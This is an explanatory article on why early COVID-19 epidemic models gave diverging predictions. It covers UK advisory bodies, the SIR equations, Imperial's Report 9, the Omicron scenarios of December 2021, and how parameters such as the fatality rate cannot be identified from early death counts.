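# COVID-19 models in public policy: why predictions diverged and how to judge a model released without review

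## Epidemic models and scientific advice in early 2020

An epidemic model is a set of mathematical rules for calculating how an infection spreads through a population. Epidemiologists have built such models since the early twentieth century, and the UK used them during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in livestock and the 2009 influenza pandemic. Reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, appeared on 31 December 2019, and by 23 March 2020 the UK government had prohibited all non-essential contact between people. Between those dates, research groups in several countries built or adapted COVID-19 models within days and released the results, often before other scientists had reviewed them and sometimes without the computer code. The models made front-page news, and their predictions differed widely. Governments cited some of these predictions when imposing and later lifting restrictions.

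### Who advised the governments

The UK government received scientific advice through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee with no standing membership that the government convenes for a particular crisis. Hallett (2025) explains in *Core decision-making and political governance*, a report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, that SAGE's job is to give decision-makers a single source of scientific advice, normally a consensus across disciplines. SAGE does not make policy. It first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired.

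The modelling came from a subgroup, SPI-M-O (the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational), which first met on 27 January. Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, who were members, report in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (2021) that the group grew to around 50 modellers from several universities and Public Health England, the national health protection agency at the time. SPI-M-O compared different teams' work and wrote consensus statements, which went to SAGE and then to ministers.

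The American arrangement was less tidy, with the President's Coronavirus Task Force both leading the federal response and keeping the president informed. The White House announced the task force, made up of officials, at the end of January. The health secretary, Alex Azar, led it until late February, when Vice President Mike Pence took over and Deborah Birx, a physician who had run the US global AIDS programme, joined as response coordinator. The task force relied on universities for modelling. Planetizen's *Straight Talk from White House Public Health Experts on What to Expect* quotes Birx at the briefing of 31 March thanking modellers from Harvard, Northeastern, Columbia and Imperial College London. The White House projected at that briefing that 100,000 to 240,000 Americans would die even if people kept to the distancing guidelines, Madhani, Freking and Alonso-Zaldivar reported for the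 Associated Press.

### Three families of model

A compartmental model divides a population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculates the flows between them without tracking individuals. Most early COVID-19 models had this form. In *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, McCabe and Donnelly (2021) reviewed 53 much-cited transmission studies from 2020 and found that they broadly followed the susceptible–infected–recovered (SIR) pattern or a variant (SEIR) with an extra "exposed" stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. Modellers add compartments as their questions require, and fifteen of the 53 studies had one for patients who needed hospital care.

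An individual-based model simulates separate people and their contacts. It places each person in a household and perhaps a school or workplace, then uses a weighted random draw to determine whether an infectious person passes the virus to someone nearby. Such a model can represent a school closure directly, by removing the contacts that happen in school. However, it needs a long list of inputs, many of them hard to measure, and its results vary from run to run because of the random draws. CovidSim, the simulation behind the Imperial College London report of 16 March 2020 known as Report 9, is an individual-based model.

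A curve-fitting model is a statistical model that extends the shape of past data forward, for example daily deaths in places where the epidemic had already peaked. It assumes that the new epidemic will rise and fall roughly as the earlier ones did. The first version of the IHME model, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington used to project COVID-19 deaths, worked largely in this way. Because a fitted curve does not represent how people infect one another, it cannot by itself show what would happen if a government closed or reopened schools.

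Brooks-Pollock and colleagues write that mechanistic models, which represent the process of infection, have the advantage of using biology and behaviour as well as past counts, but that this can require quantities nobody has yet measured. In early 2020, mechanistic models lacked measured parameters, and curve-fitting models had very few completed epidemics to fit.

### The SIR equations

The simplest compartmental model consists of three equations, which go back to work by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927:

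dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

S is the number of susceptible people, I the number currently infected (and, in this simple version, infectious), and R the number who have recovered or died and can no longer infect anyone. N is the total population, S + I + R, and t is time in days. The derivative dS/dt is the rate at which S changes. The parameter β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. As immunity builds up, the fraction S/N scales this number down. The parameter γ is the daily rate at which infected people leave the infected group, so a person stays infectious for 1/γ days on average.

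R0 (pronounced "R nought") is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no measures are in place. In the SIR model it equals β/γ, because a person who infects β others per day for 1/γ days infects β/γ in all. The epidemic grows if R0 is above one and dies out if it is below one. Epidemiologists also write R, without the zero, for the average number one case infects given current immunity and restrictions. This is different from the R in the SIR model, which is the number of recovered people.

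R0 also determines how many people an unchecked epidemic infects. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, gives an estimate of 2 to 3 for early Wuhan and equates that range with around 80% of the UK population becoming infected. The three equations yield 80% for an R0 of 2 and 94% for an R0 of 3. They assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real populations mix unevenly, which usually lowers the total.

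At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to one and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = γ(R0 − 1)I. The number of infected people then grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. It doubles every ln 2 / [γ(R0 − 1)] days, where ln 2 is about 0.69. A British planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a doubling time of 4.6 days. The SIR equations can produce both figures if people stay infectious for a little over nine days on average, though models with an exposed stage can produce them with other durations.

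Small differences in doubling time greatly change the size of an epidemic. If 1,000 infections double every six days, the slow end of the range that SPI-M-O gave for Wuhan, they grow to 32,000 in 30 days. If they double every three days, they grow to just over a million. A team within SPI-M-O later found a three-day doubling time in March 2020 data from the UK and several other European countries. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues point out that, at that speed, a country that doubled its hospital beds overnight would gain three days.

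R was around 0.8 during the UK's lockdowns, so infections fell slowly. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues calculate that if R rose to 2 when people mixed freely, each day of free mixing would take five days of lockdown to undo.

### How deadly the infection was

The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people who die, including those never diagnosed. The case fatality rate counts only people with symptoms. A cruder version, which often appeared in the press, divides deaths by confirmed cases. It makes the disease look deadlier than it is by leaving out mild infections that tests miss, and milder by leaving out later deaths among people already counted as cases.

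In its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), dated 3 February, SPI-M-O estimated that China had at least ten times as many cases as had been confirmed. Early patients who died did so an average of 15 days after their first symptoms, and SPI-M-O concluded that nobody could yet estimate the case fatality rate precisely.

A month later, SPI-M-O's best estimate of the infection fatality rate was 0.5% to 1%, ranging from 0.01% in people under 20 to 8% in those over 80. Its range for the case fatality rate was 0.25% to 4%. A case fatality rate of 0.25% cannot be right if the infection fatality rate is at least 0.5%, because people with symptoms are a subset of the infected and must die at a rate at least as high. SPI-M-O was reporting the spread of the available estimates, which were not yet consistent with each other.

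### Forecasts, scenario projections and worst cases

A forecast is a statement of what is expected to happen, and anyone can check it against the outcome. If it is badly wrong, the forecaster made an error or had bad luck.

A scenario projection describes what would happen under given conditions, whether or not those conditions are likely. *Modelling* (2023), a chapter of a British technical report on the pandemic, describes how SPI-M-O's modellers later made such projections by setting several values of R from a chosen date and running each one forward.

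A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario used for planning. The government page for the Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020) states that it should not be taken as a forecast of the most likely outcome. An earlier version, in a briefing of 28 February among the documents of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), assumed that about 80% of the population would be infected and up to 1% of those infected would die. At the upper end, that would mean more than half a million deaths in a country of 67 million.

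For some time, British planners had only a worst-case scenario. On 27 January, SPI-M-O found too little evidence to build one for the new virus, so it used the existing worst case for pandemic influenza. According to *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020), SAGE still judged on 10 March that a "most likely" scenario would not be useful until more UK data arrived, which it expected within one to two weeks.

### Peer review and preprints

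Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal normally sends it for peer review, in which other specialists in the field look for errors in the method and reasoning and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. Peer review usually takes months, and the reviewers get almost no credit for it. A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, typically on an open website where anyone can read it the same week.

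Policy advice in early 2020 was often due within days. If a modeller had submitted a paper on the day the Wuhan cluster came to light and peer review had taken three months, the reviewers' comments would have arrived after the UK locked down, when the paper was already out of date. Modellers worked quickly by reusing existing models, often of influenza, and preprints became the usual way to share results. Readers got results sooner, but without journal review. SPI-M-O's members partly made up for this by reviewing one another's work.

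In *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies*, Whitty and Collet-Fenson (2021) defend acting on unreviewed findings in an emergency, a practice in which Whitty had a stake as SAGE's co-chair. They regard peer review as a powerful filter for bad science but think its delay can be fatal in a fast emergency. They cite the British RECOVERY trial, whose investigators announced on 16 June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients. The peer-reviewed paper followed on 25 February 2021, long after doctors had changed their practice. The example is slightly favourable to their case, because the result of a large randomised trial is fairly easy to interpret from a summary, whereas a model's result depends on assumptions that a summary may leave out.

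### What nobody had measured

The largest gap in modellers' knowledge in March 2020 was how many people had been infected. Without that number, they could not calculate an infection fatality rate directly or tell how far a country's epidemic had progressed. Swab tests detected only current infections, and the UK's plan in mid-March concentrated them on intensive care units, hospital admissions and key workers, so most mild infections went uncounted. Counting past infections required antibody tests on blood from a sample of the population. Public Health England had such a test by 10 March, but was still planning how to increase capacity from 1,000 tests a week to 10,000. The minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020) call the ratio of asymptomatic to symptomatic cases the "central unknown question".

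To fill the gap, modellers used data from whatever closed groups they could find, including the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship that had an outbreak in February. They estimated the infection fatality rate from its few thousand passengers and crew and applied the result to the UK, which was a large extrapolation.

SAGE's estimates from March 2020 show how little was known about the size of the UK epidemic. On 10 March it thought the UK might have as many as 5,000 to 10,000 cases. According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), it learned on 13 March that its modelling data were five to seven days behind and concluded that there were more cases than it had thought. By 16 March it thought 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day were possible, with "great uncertainty". Growth alone cannot explain that increase, because an epidemic that doubles every five or six days roughly doubles in six days. According to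 *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), the UK had 1,950 confirmed cases in total on 17 March, fewer than the low estimate of new cases for a single day.

The growth rate was also uncertain, and estimates of it rose in the week before lockdown. On 16 March SAGE believed cases might be doubling every five to six days. Four days later SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) estimated that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days and did not rule out a reproduction number above 3. It cautioned that infections caught in hospitals might account for some of the rise. On 23 March, the day of the lockdown, *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) gave a reproduction number of 2.6 to 2.8 and a doubling time for intensive care patients of three to four days.

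No one knew how well people would follow the new rules, or what the measures already in force had achieved. Infections take time to lead to hospital admissions, so any effect would take two to three weeks to show in the intensive care figures. On 20 March, three days before the lockdown, SPI-M-O told the government that it could not meaningfully model the impact of further measures. It could say only that extending these measures nationwide would make intensive care units outside London more likely to stay within capacity.

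## Establishing what kind of statement a model makes

A figure such as 500,000 deaths can be a forecast, a scenario projection or a planning worst case, and a reader cannot tell which from the figure alone. The first step in judging a model is therefore to write next to each number what it measures, the place and period it covers, the conditions under which the modellers expect it to hold, and the probability they give it. If they gave no probability, the number is probably a scenario projection. The conditions need the most care because people tend to leave them out when they repeat a number.

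### How the Report 9 simulation worked

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of slowing the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States before a vaccine existed. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, also took part in SAGE. His team adapted CovidSim, a model they had developed to plan for pandemic influenza. Its simulated population matches the census in age and household size and follows real population density. In the model, about a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere in the community.

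The team set R0 at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed an incubation period of 5.1 days and an average generation time, the gap between one infection and the next in a chain, of 6.5 days. They took the infection fatality rate from Chinese data and adjusted it to the British age mix, which gave 0.9%, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model) of 0.4% to 1.4%. The rate rose from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people over 80. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care, that 30% of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical care patients would die. They adjusted the number of early infections in each country until the simulated deaths matched those recorded by 14 March.

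The team then tested five measures: isolating people with symptoms at home, quarantining their households, distancing for people over 70, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. For each measure, the team made assumptions about behaviour. For example, it assumed that 70% of households would comply with isolation, which would cut the sick person's contacts outside the home by 75%.

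### The projections and their conditions

With no measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of people in both Great Britain and the United States would catch the virus. About 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Demand for critical care beds would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

Multiplying Great Britain's population of about 65 million by the 81% infected and a fatality rate of 0.9% gives roughly 475,000 deaths, which is close to the model's figure. The model's figure therefore depends mainly on R0, the fatality rate and the assumption that nobody reacts to the epidemic, and little on the simulated schools and workplaces. Ferguson and colleagues called that assumption "unlikely" and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders.

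The team sorted responses into two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but lets it run its course, while suppression reduces R below one so that cases fall. The table gives the main results for R0 = 2.4.

| Scenario | Deaths, Great Britain | Deaths, United States | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 2.2 million | Whole epidemic | Nobody changes behaviour; no extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals |
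| Best mitigation policy | About 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million | One epidemic, with measures for three months (four for over-70s) | Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s; every patient gets treatment |
| Strongest suppression policy | 8,700 to 39,000 | Not tabulated | Two years | Case isolation and household quarantine throughout; general distancing and school closure switch on and off with intensive care cases |

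None of these numbers has a probability attached. The team showed how the projected British death toll without any measures changed with R0, from 410,000 at an R0 of 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6, but did not include the uncertainty in the fatality rate in its headline estimate of 510,000. If deaths were proportional to that rate, its credible interval alone would widen the estimate to a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

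The period also greatly changes the results. Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone cut deaths by only 13% to 19% if they lasted three months, because most people were still susceptible when the measures ended and the virus came back. Over two years, with distancing switched on whenever intensive care cases rose, the same three measures cut deaths by more than 80%. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as the effect of "social distancing".

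The team concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time". Even the best mitigation policy would have needed about eight times the critical care beds that either country could provide in a surge. The team had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and the UK led them to double their estimate of intensive care demand. They warned that suppression might have to last 18 months or more, until a vaccine arrived, and that it was not certain to work for that long.

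This conclusion is a recommendation, and it depends on a judgement as well as on the projections: that no government could accept hospitals overwhelmed to that degree. Many people would share that judgement, but the team had set aside the ethical and economic implications of both strategies, so a reader could accept every number in the table and still want to see the harms of suppression before agreeing that it was the only choice.

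### How the no-measures scenario became a forecast

Report 9 was easy to misread because it used "we predict" and "we would expect" to describe what would happen under a condition it considered unlikely.

On 25 March 2020, two days after the UK locked down, Ferguson told a committee of MPs that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. At the White House briefing the next day, Deborah Birx said that the British modellers had adjusted their figure from half a million to 20,000. The larger figure was for an epidemic with no measures and the smaller was for one with a lockdown, but some commentators took the lower figure as an admission that the original report had been wrong. That report, published on 16 March, already included suppression scenarios with more than 20,000 deaths and others with fewer. Ferguson replied publicly that his estimate of how lethal the virus was had not changed.

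President Trump used the American number for the opposite purpose. On 29 March he cited 2.2 million deaths as what the country had faced, and said that holding the toll to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean his administration had done a very good job. The projection assumed that neither the government nor the public would respond, but he left out the assumption about the public. Many people would have avoided crowded places without being ordered to, so the gap between 2.2 million and the actual toll overstates what policy achieved.

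England recorded about 48,000 COVID-19 deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. This neither confirms nor refutes the projection of 510,000 for Great Britain, which assumed no government measures and no changes in people's behaviour, because both occurred. It would also be wrong to call the difference the number of lives saved. Later evidence can test the inputs, such as the infection fatality rate, and any statement whose conditions held. Ferguson's forecast of 20,000 deaths was such a statement because it was made with the lockdown in force, and it was far too low.

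The same mistake can happen with models of past events. In November 2025 Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry, said that locking down one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. According to the executive summary of her report, modelling had "established" this. In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the word overstated the certainty of the result. He also found that the summary described the wrong condition, because it mentioned only an earlier lockdown. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the modelled scenario moved both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March a week earlier.

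In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the academic paper behind the figure had not made the second condition clear, which the regulator also acknowledged, and that the inquiry's view on timing rested on much other evidence. Both points are fair, but anyone who took the 23,000 as the effect of an earlier lockdown alone was attributing the combined effect of two policies to one of them.

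### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

Scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant in November 2021. By mid-December SPI-M-O estimated that Omicron infections in Britain were doubling about every two days. England had just brought in "Plan B", which included working from home, masks in many indoor places and vaccine or test passes for large venues. Ministers had to decide whether to impose more restrictions.

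On 15 December SPI-M-O (2021) summarised scenarios from modelling groups at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick. It compared Plan B with two stages of England's "roadmap" out of lockdown that spring. At Step 1 schools were open but most shops were shut, and Step 2 also allowed shops and outdoor hospitality to open. The last row of the table shows what happened, based on the hospital data in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*.

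| England | Peak infections per day | Peak hospital admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 600,000 to 2 million | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Measures like Step 2 | 400,000 to 1.5 million | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Measures like Step 1, while in force | 200,000 to 1 million | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Outcome, with Plan B only (seven-day averages) | No direct count | 2,040 | 253 |

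SPI-M-O wrote above its table that the figures were "not forecasts or predictions". Each range roughly summarises many model runs with different assumptions. It is not a prediction interval, because SPI-M-O gave no probability that the outcome would fall inside it.

However, some numbers in the same statement were forecasts. SPI-M-O called it "highly likely" (80% to 90% on its scale) that England would have between 1,000 and 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year. This was easier to predict because many of those patients had already caught the virus. The forecast did well, as the average peaked at 2,040 on 1 January.

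The distinction had weakened by the next day, 16 December, when SAGE met. According to its minutes, *SAGE 99 Minute* (2021), modelling without further intervention "indicates a peak of at least 3,000 hospital admissions per day". The minutes also note many uncertainties, but the quoted statement reads much more like a forecast than the table did.

Newspapers and broadcasters tended to pick out the largest numbers. *Covid: Omicron study suggests major wave in January*, from BBC News, reported one LSHTM scenario with 492,000 hospital admissions by the end of April. The most optimistic LSHTM scenario without new restrictions had 175,000. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint from LSHTM*, the Edinburgh epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse called the study useful for planning but cautioned against treating its results as firm. In January, Simmons wrote in *Sage 'scenarios' vs actual*,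 a running comparison in the *Spectator*, that deaths "were said by Sage to peak" at 600 to 6,000 a day, and compared this with the 262 reported on one Saturday.

Comparing the Plan B scenarios with what happened is legitimate, unlike comparing actual deaths with Report 9's 510,000, because England did keep Plan B and add nothing to it. Peak admissions were about a third below the bottom of the Plan B range, and peak deaths were less than half the lowest projected figure. Calling the projections scenarios does not excuse the error, but they also depended on other conditions, at least one of which failed. The modellers had assumed that people would behave as they had under similar measures before. Graham Medley, the LSHTM epidemiologist who chaired SPI-M-O, told MPs on 2 March 2022 that behaviour had changed around 15 December on the scale of a lockdown (Science and Technology Committee, *UK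 science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022).

Medley also named the generation time, which turned out to be shorter for Omicron than for Delta, the variant it replaced. For a given growth rate, a shorter generation time means each person infects fewer others, so the peak is earlier and lower (*SAGE 103 Minutes*, 2022).

Some of the underlying runs had come close to the outcome. Keeling and Dyson (2024) reviewed the projections, including those from their own group at Warwick, in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*. In LSHTM's most optimistic case of 11 December, admissions peaked at between 1,500 and 3,700 a day without new restrictions, a range that contains the actual peak. But Omicron then grew faster than LSHTM had assumed, and the group raised its optimistic range to between 4,000 and 7,000, further from what happened.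 Some Warwick runs also matched the peak, while others were several times too high. Keeling and Dyson concluded that the hard part was choosing among plausible projections.

### The dispute over mild outcomes

The most contested assumption was Omicron's severity. LSHTM assumed that its intrinsic severity, meaning the risk to a person with no immunity, was the same as Delta's. Warwick ran four levels, from 10% to 100% of Delta's severity. The chairs of SPI-M-O explained in a statement of 19 December that Omicron could infect many people whom vaccines or earlier infection still protected against serious illness. Its realised severity, the share of actual infections that lead to hospital, could therefore be lower than Delta's even if its intrinsic severity was equal. In the LSHTM model, realised severity in younger age groups was about half that of Delta. In its slides for SPI-M-O of 22 December,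 *Omicron scenarios* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021), the LSHTM team acknowledged "substantial confusion" over what equal severity meant. By then it had added a scenario with 70% of Delta's severity.

The complaint that modellers had left out mild outcomes began with a Twitter exchange on 18 December. Fraser Nelson, the editor of the *Spectator*, described it in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*. He had asked Medley about an analysis by the bank JP Morgan, which noted that LSHTM assumed Delta-like severity throughout, although early South African reports suggested a milder disease. According to City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*, Medley answered that officials and ministers cared only about scenarios that called for a decision, and that modellers "model what we are asked to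 model". The Conservative MP John Redwood was among those who took this as an admission. He complained in *Mr Javid's arguments for greater lockdown* that modellers had distorted the task of weighing risks by leaving out better outcomes.

On severity, the complaint was right about LSHTM but wrong about Warwick, whose runs went down to 10% of Delta's severity. The SPI-M-O chairs noted that the published table had used Warwick's runs at 20% to 50%. Even at 20% severity, with no further measures, Warwick projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day, because a milder variant would have to be much more transmissible to explain the observed growth. The complaint was also right that the published range leaned towards bad outcomes, since the actual peak fell below it.

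In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Freedman called the affair a misunderstanding that Medley's tweets had made more likely. Medley gave MPs a fuller account at the March hearing. He said nobody told the modellers what to model, but they discussed the questions with officials because modelling something of no interest to decision-makers would be pointless. His greatest worry as chair was that the government might ask why nobody had warned it how bad things could get. He also accepted that the low end of a set of scenarios should look better than what actually happens, and that this time it had not.

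In December 2021, ministers had to decide whether to impose new restrictions, and a mild scenario was as relevant to that choice as a severe one. If the wave was going to stay manageable under Plan B, new restrictions would have been a heavy burden for little benefit. This is a weakness in the idea that mild scenarios need no decision.

Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, told Medley that ministers have to judge which scenarios are likely, and that without help from the people who know most, they can only make an uneducated guess. Medley replied that the modellers' guesses might be only slightly better than anyone else's, and that if they pointed to one scenario, ministers would forget the rest. He compared the scenarios to the illustrations in a savings plan, which show returns at several interest rates but don't predict the rate. SPI-M-O had once said which outcome it expected, in September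 2021, and had been wrong.

Some of that caution was reasonable. A modeller cannot put a useful probability on what ministers will do, because that is the ministers' own choice, and public behaviour is hard to predict. But Medley told MPs that with more time the group could have asked experts to estimate severity and turned their estimates into probabilities. Ministers would have learned more from even rough probabilities than from a tenfold range of deaths.

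Danish modellers found an easier way to help than assigning probabilities to scenarios in advance. Camilla Holten-Møller, who chaired Denmark's expert modelling group, told the same hearing that her team had published Omicron scenarios with two levels of severity on 17 December. On 6 January they plotted actual admissions on the same charts and reported that the scenario with half of Delta's severity now looked more likely.

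### Questions to put to a published number

1. What is the quantity, and does any official record measure the same thing? At the March hearing the MP Aaron Bell set the projected 600,000 to 2 million infections a day against a peak of 212,000 reported cases. Reported cases include only people who test positive, so the real gap was smaller. Death counts differ too. The UK published one count of people who died within 28 days of a positive test and another based on death certificates. In the first wave the 28-day count was too low, because few people could get a test. During Omicron it was higher than the count from certificates.

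2. Which place and which dates does it cover? Great Britain leaves out Northern Ireland, and England leaves out Scotland and Wales as well. A peak day and a total for the whole wave are different quantities, even when both appear as "deaths".

3. What has to be true for the number to hold? It helps to list government measures, public behaviour and the properties of the virus separately, then check which of these conditions have since been met.

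4. Does the number have a probability? If it comes with a range, find out whether that is a prediction interval or the spread of several scenarios. Only a prediction interval states how often the outcome should fall inside it.

5. Who chose the scenarios, and for what decision? A set of scenarios that officials commissioned to test whether hospitals will cope is likely to include more bad outcomes than good ones. Its midpoint is not a best guess.

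6. Is this the modellers' own wording? Look for the original document, and for words such as "if", "could" and "unlikely" that a summary or headline has removed.

7. What observation would show that the statement is wrong? For a forecast, it is the outcome. For a scenario projection, it is an outcome in a place where the conditions held, or a measurement that contradicts one of the inputs. If no observation could count against the number, it can illustrate an argument but cannot serve as evidence for it.

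## Finding the assumptions that the data do not settle

Two models can match the same death counts and imply very different epidemics. In March 2020, Imperial College's CovidSim and a much simpler model from the University of Oxford both reproduced the UK's first recorded deaths. In CovidSim, almost nobody in Britain had caught the virus yet, while in one Oxford scenario 68% of the population already had. The models differed because of a quantity that nobody had measured or could work out from the death counts.

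### Why models disagree

Models can differ in the quantity they predict, the scenario they assume, the data they use, their structure and their parameter values.

Estimates disagree only when they are for the same quantity under the same conditions. Report 9's best-known number was a count of future deaths, and the Oxford team's was the share of people already infected, so the two did not directly contradict each other. Ferguson's figures of 510,000 and 20,000 deaths did not conflict either, because they were projections for different conditions.

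Differences in data are easy to miss because two datasets can have the same name. France's official count of COVID-19 deaths covered only people who died in hospital, according to *Using early data to estimate the actual infection fatality ratio from COVID-19* (2020), so a model fitted to it will underestimate total deaths unless the modellers correct for those outside hospital. Modellers can also choose which data to fit. *What Can We Estimate from Fatality and Infectious Case Data* (2020) fits the same SIR model to China's deaths and then to its confirmed cases. In the model, the two are proportional, but the number of confirmed cases also depends on how many people a country tests.

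A model's structure is the set of processes it represents. In the basic SIR model everyone is equally easy to infect, so with an R0 of 2.5 infections start to fall once 60% of people are immune. If some people are much more exposed or susceptible than others, the virus tends to infect them early, and infections start to fall sooner. Two teams could therefore agree on R0 and the deaths recorded so far but disagree about when the epidemic would peak.

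Parameter values are the numbers that go into a model's equations, such as R0 or the infection fatality rate. Differences in these values are the easiest to find, because a reader can often compare two models' lists of inputs line by line.

A reader with access to both models can find out which differences matter by removing them one at a time. The reader first has both models predict the same quantity under the same scenario, then fits both to the same data, and finally gives both the same parameter values. Any gap that remains between the predictions comes from the models' structure.

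### What death counts can and cannot identify

A parameter is identifiable if its value can be determined from the available data. If two sets of parameter values would produce the same data, fitting the model to those data gives no reason to prefer one set over the other, however close the fit.

Suppose 100 people have died in a country of 67 million, deaths follow infection by 18 days, and infections have been doubling every three days. If the virus kills 1% of the people it infects, 10,000 people had caught it by 18 days ago. If it kills 0.01%, a million had. Six doublings in 18 days multiply infections by 64, so at the 1% fatality rate about 640,000 people, or 1% of the population, have now been infected. At 0.01%, the same growth would bring the total to 64 million, nearly the whole country, but growth would slow before then because infectious people would increasingly meet others who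 had already had the virus. With an R0 of 2.4, the SIR equations give a total of about 43% of the population, with daily infections at their peak and about to fall.

Both epidemics have produced 100 deaths, and in both the death count has doubled every three days. A hundredfold difference in infections is about 6.6 doublings, so the second epidemic need only have started about 20 days earlier. Nobody saw the first infections, so the death counts do not rule out an earlier start.

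Without restrictions or changes in behaviour, each of the two epidemics would eventually infect about 88% of people, but the first would kill about 590,000 and the second about 5,900.

The algebra shows where the information goes missing. While an epidemic is small, total deaths on day t are

D(t) = N × f × z₀ × e^(r(t − ψ))

where N is the population, f the infection fatality rate, z₀ the share of people infected by day zero, r the daily growth rate and ψ the number of days from infection to death. With N and ψ known, the death counts determine r and the product f × z₀, but not f and z₀ separately, just as the area of a rectangle does not determine its sides. Making f a hundred times smaller and z₀ a hundred times larger gives the same curve.

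Early data do not settle R0 either. An epidemic that doubles every three days fits an R0 of 2 if people stay infectious for 4.3 days on average, and an R0 of 3 if they stay infectious for 8.7 days. *What Can We Estimate from Fatality and Infectious Case Data* concludes that R0 can't be estimated reliably until some time has passed, and that nobody yet knew how long that would take for COVID-19.

More data on deaths would eventually distinguish the two epidemics, because the second would slow down even without restrictions. But the UK locked down on 23 March 2020, so either immunity or the restrictions could have explained a slowdown in April.

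Adding detail to a model may not solve the problem and can make it worse. *A Modified PINN Approach for Identifiable Compartmental Models in Epidemiology* (2022) analyses models with two groups of infected people whose deaths appear separately in the data. In one of these models, the data cannot identify most parameters unless the modeller knows the death rate in one group or assumes that both groups have the same rate. Giving the model two transmission rates would be more realistic, but the data could then identify the parameters only if one of those rates were already known.

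### The Oxford model

Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, applied an SIR model to the UK and Italy and released the results on 24 March 2020. The eight authors included Sunetra Gupta, a professor of theoretical epidemiology who became the study's public face. Three equations make up the model:

dy/dt = βy(1 − z) − σy

dz/dt = βy(1 − z)

Λ(t) = N × ρ × θ × z(t − ψ)

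Here y is the share of the population that is infectious, z is the share that has ever caught the virus, and σ is the rate at which people stop being infectious, written as γ in the earlier SIR equations. The third equation gives total deaths, Λ. The team assumed that only a small fraction of the population, ρ, was at risk of severe disease, and a person with severe disease died with probability θ. The infection fatality rate is therefore ρ × θ.

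The team took its values for θ (about 14%) and the delay from infection to death (about 17 days) from earlier studies. It found no earlier studies to support a value for ρ, and tried values centred on 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.1%. It then fitted the model to the first 15 days of UK deaths, 5 to 19 March, to exclude any effect of control measures. The fit could adjust the date when transmission began.

The table shows what three of the values of ρ imply for the UK. The last column assumes that everyone in the country catches the virus.

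| Assumed share at risk of severe disease (ρ) | Implied infection fatality rate | Share infected by 19 March | Most deaths possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | About 5% | 936,000 |
| 1% | 0.14% | 36% to 40% | 94,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 68% | 9,400 |

With ρ at 1%, raising R0 from 2.25 to 2.75 increased the share infected from 36% to 40%. With R0 at 2.25, cutting ρ from 1% to 0.1% increased it from 36% to 68%. To match the same deaths with the lower ρ, transmission had to start only about six days earlier, in late January. For Italy, the model with ρ at 0.1% estimated that 80% of the population had been infected by 6 March.

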